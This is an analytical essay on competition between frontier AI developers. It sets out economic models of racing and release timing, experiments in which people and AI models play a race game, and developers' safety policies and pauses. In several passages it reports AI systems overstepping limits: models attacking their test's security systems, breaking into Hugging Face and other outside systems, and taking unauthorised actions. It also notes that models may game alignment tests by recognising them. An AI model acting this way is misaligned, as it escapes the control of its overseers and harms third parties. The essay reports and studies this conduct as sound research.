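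A firm may even gain by slowing down alone, if its rivals believe it will keep its word. In the small contest with two developers and D = 1, both normally spend 20% on speed. If one commits to 10%, the other's best response is about 15%. The risk then falls from 20% to 13%, and the developer that held back has an expected payoff of 0.22 instead of 0.20, although its rival gains more, with 0.38. A rule limiting both to 10% would give each of them 0.35.

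The finding that more firms mean more danger depends on who can cause the catastrophe. An earlier model by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), has the opposite result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* assumes that a catastrophe happens if any developer's technology crosses some unknown threshold. Each developer chooses how powerful and unrestricted to make its technology, x. If everyone survives, its probability of winning the prize is proportional to x^α. A larger α makes a small technical lead more decisive.

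Any developer more cautious than the most reckless one is taking a handicap for nothing, since its caution does not lower the danger. In equilibrium they therefore all match the most reckless. When the risk rises in a straight line with x, Polborn's formula for the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

1 ÷ [1 + (N² ÷ (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) ÷ (απ)],

where π is the value of the prize to the developer that wants it most, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth only a tenth of that loss. If α = 3, the probability is 6.7% with two developers and 4.5% with five. If α = 30, so that a 1% technical lead improves a developer's odds by about a third, the probability is 42% with two developers and 32% with five. A single developer would choose a safer level than either group, but two are worse than five.

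More developers help here because each of them faces the whole danger of going further. When all are at the same level, whoever takes the next step may trigger the catastrophe, which would harm that developer just as much whether there are two developers or five. But a small step is less likely to win the prize when there are more rivals. In the small contest, by contrast, only the winner's AI can cause harm, so a developer's own recklessness matters less as its chance of winning shrinks.

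The better assumption for AI depends on the danger. If the first AGI determines the whole outcome, only the winning developer's precautions matter. If any frontier model could escape control or help someone make a pathogen, Polborn's threshold is the better assumption. Neither model is evidence that there are now too many or too few developers.

### When to release a model

Developers also compete over release dates. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it pays for some of the harm and withdraws the product in the next period. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

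A numerical example, which follows their equations, shows how a race starts. Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million in profit in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the technology is unsafe, in which case a firm alone in the market would have to pay $950 million. Either both products have the same flaw or both are safe, and testing would reveal which. The firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market. One firm's expected profit is then as follows.

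| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits and tests | $45 million | $36 million |
| The firm releases now | $49 million | $42.5 million |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and expect $42.5 million each, although they could have had $45 million each if both had waited.

If the first firm keeps only 55% of the market, each firm would do whatever it expected the other to do, whether that was to wait or to release early. Choi and colleagues call early release in this case a race driven by "fear of missing out". Reassuring each firm that the other will wait might be enough to stop this race, but it would not be enough at 60%. At 52%, both firms wait whatever they expect of each other.

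Firms that build on similar methods face correlated risks, which make a race more likely. If each of two products has a 90% chance of being safe, both will be safe 90% of the time if they share the same flaw, but only 81% of the time if their flaws are independent. A firm benefits from a head start over its rival only if both products turn out to be safe, so shared risks make the head start more valuable.

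But correlation can also make firms wait too long. If the products share a flaw and testing is unreliable, a rival's release is the best available test. Suppose the products have a 13% chance of being unsafe, testing catches 75% of flaws, the first firm keeps 52% of the market, and the other numbers stay the same. If both firms released now, each would expect about $25 million. But each would rather let the other go first and learn from the result, so both wait and expect about $16 million.

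This delay is a mistake only when judged by the firms' joint profits. When the harm to society is very large and later profits don't count for too much more than earlier ones, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if both firms wait. In that case, what they call "insufficient entry" may benefit the public.

They also calculate how much a firm should pay for harm. If a safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives its customers a benefit of C, and an unsafe one costs society D in total, the right liability is

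L = D ÷ (1 + C).

For example, if customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. It receives only a quarter of the benefit from releasing a safe product, so having to pay for all the harm would make it too cautious.

This rule gives a monopolist the right incentive and makes two firms' joint profits a good guide to what society wants, but it doesn't stop each firm from trying to beat the other. To address this, Choi and colleagues suggest encouraging more varied technology and reducing the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models. Where these measures aren't enough, they see a case for direct regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

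Higher liability could also end the race in the example, but only if the firm had to pay more than $1,080 million. For a real catastrophe, the payment needed might be more than the firm is worth.

The result depends entirely on the first-mover advantage. When testing is perfect and an early lead brings no lasting gain, neither firm has a reason to release a product that is likely to lose money now. Choi and colleagues give plausible sources for such an advantage, including user data and the cost of switching to another product, but they do not measure it. Firms in the model can wait and test but cannot invest in making products safer, so it does not cover how much a developer spends on safety research. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, but withdrawal would not help against an AI system that had already escaped control.

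### Gan's estimate: 18 months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much difference a race could make in practice. It considers the period between the arrival of an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research, which always gets 5%.

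The danger of losing control of AI grows with its capability and with the speed of progress. Safety research lowers it by building up knowledge over time, so a month's delay can make every later step safer. Gan compares how much a month of delay must reduce the total danger before a developer will accept it. For a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer, the threshold is r, the monthly rate at which developers discount future profits. For developers who are racing, it is

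Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing developer therefore refuses many delays that the industry as a whole would accept. It bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it may lose the prize if it delays.

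| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research into stronger models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
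| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops research into stronger models, at least at first. Progress continues because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months there is nearly 3,000 times as much of it, so even a tiny share supports a lot of research. The benchmark includes only the developers' own interests. It leaves out both the benefits the public would miss during the delay and the public's losses from a catastrophe.

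Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of developers as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research, and then chose κ to make this their best strategy. He set the benefit of safety research to match the scenario's estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. The 69 months and the 6% are results of the model, but they depend on all these choices. Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

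It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from the prize for speed, because the answer depends on the order in which Gan changes the model. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if he does it first, but only 39% if he does it after making each developer bear all the danger it adds. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

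Even these figures may overstate the prize's effect. Gan fitted κ to make developers race at the assumed speed, so the model attributes to the prize any hurry that its other parts don't explain. Real developers might hurry for other reasons, such as revenue from customers, which the model leaves out, or a belief that the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers in the model use more than half of their computing power for research even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%. A developer that took these estimates as the risk at full speed would hurry even without a rival, though Gan argues that the risk at full speed should be higher.

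If safety research did not build up protective knowledge, neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would slow down in Gan's model, because delay would only mean more time spent with dangerous systems. More productive safety research lowers the risk, but developers respond by speeding up, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the improvement. The model leaves out safety research that also makes AI more capable or attracts customers. With such research, a developer could spend more on safety without falling behind.

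In this model, restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A pledge that covers safety checks but does not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, does not change the incentive to race.

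### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that developers would stop racing if they all published their findings about capability at once. Everyone would then work from the same knowledge, so nobody could get ahead and speed would not help anyone win the prize.

Publication also corrects how developers weigh the danger. A developer that keeps its findings secret gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but bears only a third of the added danger. If it publishes them, its research brings everyone's finish forward by a smaller amount and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each developer then faces the same balance of benefit and danger as the whole industry, so each has reason to slow to the pace of the common rule.

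This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable themselves. A developer that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but if it had already shared everything it knows with that rival, it would have no lead to defend.

Gan describes an ideal form of publication. If developers delayed publishing by a few months or kept some research private, they would gain a head start and part of the race would return. Foreign rivals could also read the published findings. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model does not count what criminals or terrorists might do with published research.

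Developers would also need a reason to publish. The first to publish would give away its lead and gain nothing unless the others followed. Releasing an open-weight model is only a partial step, because the developer can still keep secret its methods for building the next one.

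## Whether rivalry has led developers to cut safety: experiments and the record

The economic models predict what a calculating developer would do in a race. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, but only with small stakes. The record of AI companies covers decisions made with real stakes, but every frontier developer has rivals, so none shows how a developer would behave without competition.

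### People in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

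A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people who liked gambling in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often. But people behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%.

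The payoffs may help explain the first failure. The table shows a player's expected points, calculated from the rules of the game, in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and it adds only 7% or 10% to the chance of a setback in the two riskier versions. A high maximum chance of a setback therefore deters constant recklessness but does little to deter a single Unsafe move to get ahead of a cautious rival. The rival can respond with an Unsafe move too, and many did.

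A rival's last move was the strongest predictor of what a player did next. For players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 80–90%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of a larger lead was to raise the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

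Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect. Under the game's rules, only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a trailing player who chooses Unsafe collects the higher payment and risks nothing unless he catches up. What looks like fear of losing may therefore partly be a response to these rules. A real developer in fourth place has no such protection if its model breaks into someone's computers.

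### How much difference competition makes

Every version of this race included a rival, so it can't show how people would behave without one. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random, and divided 18,123 participants among those 45.

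In the pooled results, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, the typical person in competition behaves worse than about 54% of people outside it, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results also varied across designs by much more than chance would explain. The spread in their true effects was about 1.6 times the average standard error of a single design's estimate, so the result of any one experiment, including the AI race, is a poor guide to the result of the next. The small average effect does not reassure me about AI companies, where the prize is enormous and managers can promote the people who deliver fastest. But it counts against the idea that rivalry reliably corrupts people.

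### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026) had AI models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. They compared seven models with the people in the original experiment over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
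| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Geminis. People varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two.

These rates would matter if developers let AI agents make decisions about their own race, because the choice of model would then partly determine how reckless the race became. But the models may not have understood the game. The main comprehension test covered only a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When Pham and colleagues gave it the correct figures for the current round, its share of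 Unsafe choices went from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap. The lack of a fall is unsurprising, because an Unsafe move has the higher payoff in every round.

Some models also played in races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time, whatever its position. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies, unlike in some of the economic models.

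### The "Intelligence Rising" games

Role-playing games allow more complex strategies than a choice between two buttons. In "Intelligence Rising", teams play AI companies and governments over several simulated years. They decide what to research and deploy, and can negotiate, spy or regulate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that races repeatedly destabilised the games, and that good outcomes nearly always needed cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

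These accounts come from the people who ran the games. They had no comparison games without a race, and they wrote the rules that decide how dangerous racing is. The games are better evidence about how intelligent adults persuade themselves to race than about how often real companies do so. Players also knew that the catastrophe would end with the game.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The best case for a race to the top begins with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", tiers of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

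OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework after eight months. Anthropic (2026) says both followed its example "within a few months". Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts only in February 2025.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei describes how imitation of responsible practices is supposed to work. When new employees join his company because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is competition for staff, who may care more than customers do about dangers to the rest of the world. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and presents his method as a way to counter it.

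Government pressure is another possible explanation for the spread of frameworks. In autumn 2023 Britain asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team that October. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the following one, in Paris in February 2025. That promise explains the cluster of frameworks published that month much better than rivalry does.

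Anthropic probably influenced the content of the later frameworks, which share its basic design of tying safeguards to danger thresholds. It is less clear whether competition led any developer to adopt one. Copying an expensive safeguard that no government had asked for would be stronger evidence of that than copying a document. Anthropic points out that some companies have introduced filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons, though they may have been responding to the same danger at the same time.

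The race to the top did have one lasting effect. California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks in setting common rules for frontier developers.

### Rinehart's argument that competition improves alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think-tank that favours free markets, argues that, contrary to the usual worry about rivalry, pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

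Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, an AI system that tests other models. It puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sycophancy, sabotage or help with misuse, and a second model scores the results. He reports that misaligned behaviour in these tests fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, on the value of having a score that researchers can work to improve.

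Rinehart says little about why competition should have this effect, but a plausible reason is that customers want AI models they can control. A company won't give an agent access to its accounts if the agent lies about what it has done. For this kind of harm, safety is part of what customers are buying, and in the model with three developers, the race became much less intense when safety work also helped a developer to win.

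However, a downward trend during a period of competition does not show that competition caused it. Researchers learned a great deal in 2025 and might have learned it under a monopoly too. xAI does not fit the argument well, because it faced the same market but, as Rinehart acknowledges, did not follow the same trend as the others. Scores can also improve because models learn to recognise a test, or because developers train towards what the test measures. To show that buyers drove the improvement, one would want evidence that developers gained or lost business after their models' alignment changed, and that they improved fastest in the behaviours customers check.

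*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) provides a later example. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a set task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and its successor, Astra, in none. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI advertised Astra as its most aligned model, as Rinehart would expect. But it also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which it would be unlikely to do if sales were its only motive. The more obvious trigger for the changes was a break-in by one of OpenAI's own models a few weeks earlier.

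### Shorter tests and a conditional promise

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to look for dangers in new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, but sometimes only days for newer models. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

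Both accounts could be true. A developer that releases a small update every few weeks needs less time to test each one than it needed for GPT-4, and software can run tests overnight that once took a team a month. But some dangers only emerge when a person spends a long time with a model. In the same month, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. If developers tested for fewer days when a rival's launch was near, and for longer when it wasn't, that would be good evidence that competition was shortening the tests. No developer publishes records detailed enough to check this.

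Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and added a provision for competition. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI stated, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the level of risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

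The clause assumes that withholding a dangerous capability protects nobody once it is freely available elsewhere, which is sometimes correct. But if two developers had the same clause, each could lower its standards in response to the other, leading to a slow race to the bottom. The condition that a developer stay above its rival limits how far it can lower its standards in a single step, though the rival may then lower its own again. The clause describes only what OpenAI allowed itself to do. A public announcement that it was using the clause would be the clearest possible sign that competition was affecting its safety standards.

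### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic had already revised its policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. On 14 May 2025 it removed the threat of sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its third safety level, which it brought into force the same month. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend on such insiders stealing a model. These changes made the policy easier to meet, though Anthropic's explanations for them are reasonable.

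Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its stated reason is a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

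An appendix ties some of Anthropic's commitments to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
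| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic made no promise to delay in the hardest case, a close race against a careless rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the most risks when the race is close.

The second promise is more hopeful because it could give developers the reassurance that, in Choi and colleagues' model, may be enough to stop a race when the first-mover advantage is modest. But Anthropic must first be confident about its competitors' private safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack the information.

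Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. In its announcement, the company gave three reasons: it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, particularly for biology; American politics had turned against regulation; and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, in a report Anthropic cites, calls the highest standard of security for a model "currently not possible". A monopolist would also have faced the first and third problems.

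Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while less careful ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a race to the bottom that, by its own account, it had not yet been in. Critics were right that the new policy was weaker than what many people thought Anthropic had promised. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier versions had always allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones.

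Anthropic published the new policy during its dispute with the Pentagon, which concerned different rules. Axios took the policy as a sign that companies were loosening their safeguards "in the race to be first". The appendix offers a way to test whether rivalry caused the change. If every serious competitor adopted strong, visible safeguards and Anthropic still refused to wait for its own, rivalry would look more like an excuse than a cause. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4.

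### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Anthropic was not alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* summarises the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators to grade nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

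The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems reached specified levels of danger. They called this "moving the goalposts". Preparation for existential risks, such as a system escaping human control, was the weakest area across the industry.

These grades depend on who awards them, and the panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both prominent in warning about advanced AI. It relied largely on public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral, a French developer, objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The weakening of pause commitments is the most reliable finding, because anyone can compare the old texts with the new.

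A race to the bottom would explain why four rivals relaxed the same promise, but so would a common cause. All four are American companies or belong to one, so they faced the same change in politics, and all four may have found their thresholds hard to measure. AI has no comparison group like the New York garages that had no customers to lose. The next best evidence would be whether one company's retreat regularly precedes the others', and whether the other companies' boards discussed it.

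Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, blames the companies for the race itself. He told Axios that they had stalled broad regulation for years, when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, competition is less of an outside force than their policies imply, because a common rule could have relieved the pressure and some developers helped to stall one.

The index is also an attempt to make developers compete on safety. Five companies completed its survey, though hardly any had wanted to take part at first, and Tegmark says the index already affects their internal discussions. This effect would be easier to believe if a company changed an expensive practice after a bad grade, since filling in a questionnaire takes little effort.

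Together with Rinehart's evidence, the record roughly fits the economic models. Developers have improved behaviour that customers can see, and backed away from promises about dangers that would mostly affect everybody else. The fit isn't perfect, since better refusals to help hackers also protect people who aren't customers.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A month after the index appeared, OpenAI, one of the companies it had criticised, slowed work on a model. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking skills. Separately, OpenAI found signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would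 slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

OpenAI's own pages confirm the pause, although headlines sometimes merged two separate measures. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well.) It also said that its largest planned run of this kind "remains on hold" while it did smaller experiments. On 1 September it reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

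OpenAI wrote that the measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4–15 million. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, gives OpenAI's second-quarter revenue as $6.7 billion, so even the higher figure is about five hours' revenue. The lost weeks hurt OpenAI more, because the lead in this market changes hands that quickly.

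OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its revenue had grown by 18% on the previous quarter, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion and Anthropic had earned over $11.5 billion in the same three months. Some investors were disappointed, according to Liu. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and would have to keep producing better models to justify them. OpenAI chose to wait, although a player this far behind in the racing experiment would have had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe.

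OpenAI's pause shows that competition doesn't always prevent a developer from stopping, at least for a few weeks. The reasons for the pause are less certain. The simplest explanation is new evidence about risk, because a model had just attacked a real company and the next one was better at hacking. Sam Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as Forkast quotes him. Fear of liability would also have been a reason to pause, since a second victim could have asked in court why OpenAI had carried on.

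Government pressure may have contributed to the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of it voluntarily, which suggests that nobody ordered it. But American lawmakers were calling for new measures after the incidents, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. If OpenAI expected a law, it had a reason to show that it could restrain itself.

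According to Liu, others speculated online that the pause was marketing, or that "safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not tell whether the pause was sincere. OpenAI promised a technical report on the break-in, but it set the new requirements itself and judged when it had met them. It also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

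The pause was probably easier because OpenAI's main rival had similar problems. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, and in early August Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by the newest models of both companies. Altman said that he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. By late October Astra was one point from the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so OpenAI had not lost its place by pausing for a few weeks. A harder test would be a months-long pause while a rival without such problems was about to release something better.

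### Anthropic's six-week delay

A second pause came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei added that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

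Anthropic's best public model was then at or near the top of the rankings, with OpenAI close behind. The delay therefore fits the finding that players in the lead are freer to be careful. But in its February policy, Anthropic promised to hold back alone only when it had a clear lead. Unless its unreleased model is far ahead of anything its competitors have, Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage that the policy did not require.

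The company also had political reasons for the delay. Amodei announced it in an essay proposing a law to pace frontier AI, following his September call for a slowdown. He presented the company's voluntary steps as proof that it believed in the proposal, and a company is more persuasive in asking for limits when it has already slowed down.

The behaviour of OpenAI and Google over the six weeks will be better evidence about competition than Anthropic's motives are. If they hold back comparable models until they have comparable protections, that will be the best example so far of a race to the top. It will be hard to blame anything but the race if they release stronger models and Anthropic ends its delay before finishing the work.

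## Agreements between rivals to slow down

Anthropic's six-week delay binds only Anthropic, so the company may lose ground to developers that don't delay. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but that would be an agreement to compete less, which competition law normally prohibits.

### When a safety agreement is also a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to sell less or charge more, so that they profit at their customers' expense. A safety agreement limits something dangerous. An agreement between developers to share tests for dangerous behaviour is easy to classify, because it takes nothing from their customers. So is an agreement to fix subscription prices, which protects nobody. An agreement to delay new models is harder to classify, because it can be both a cartel and a safety agreement.

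Suppose two developers each plan to spend $3 billion on a better model this year. Because both will release one, neither will win customers from the other or be able to charge more, but customers will get $8 billion of benefit. The developers then agree to skip this year's models. The table shows the gains and losses, in billions of dollars, both if skipping them lowers the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1% and if there was never any danger.

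| | Real danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| The two developers | +6 | +6 |
| Their customers | −8 | −8 |
| Everyone, from the lower risk | +10 | 0 |
| Total | +8 | −2 |

The developers gain $6 billion whether or not the agreement makes anyone safer, so they would sign it in either case, and the wording could be the same. An outsider has to estimate the danger to tell a useful agreement from a harmful one, and the developers hold most of the evidence. An agreement that was justified at first can also continue after the danger has passed. If the developers decide when to resume, they have a financial reason to conclude that the danger remains.

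### When rivals hold back without a contract

An agreement also has to hold when the firms are tempted to break it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government to make them. Gan cites their model, which allows for more restraint than his own. His developers each choose one research share and keep to it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at any time.

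Each of the two firms chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety measures improve at a steady pace of their own, slower than full speed. There is no danger while these measures can handle the more capable AI. Once they can't, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount.

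The simplest version has the same danger however far AI has outrun safety. Write g for the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and λ for the yearly rate of disaster. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a yearly rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. If the two start level and "pace", advancing exactly as fast as safety does, each is worth

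P = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

times its current yearly profit. If both race at full speed forever, each is worth

R = 1 ÷ [r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level both firms prefer the race, so an agreement to pace cannot last. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the danger is great enough that the leading firm would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two levels the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

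Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, α is 40%, β is 30% and r is 15%. Racing is the only lasting outcome if the danger is below 5% a year, and constant racing ends if it is above 20%. At 10%, each firm is worth 10 times its current profit if both pace and 6.7 times if both race. They may still race, because a firm that slows down alone gives up half its growth while its rival catches up. An agreement would be most useful here, because each firm wants to hold back if the other does and only needs to be confident that the other will.

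A danger that is "low" in this model could be very high by everyone else's standards. The firms count only their own lost profits, so in the example they would race if the danger were 4% a year, which adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the public's losses.

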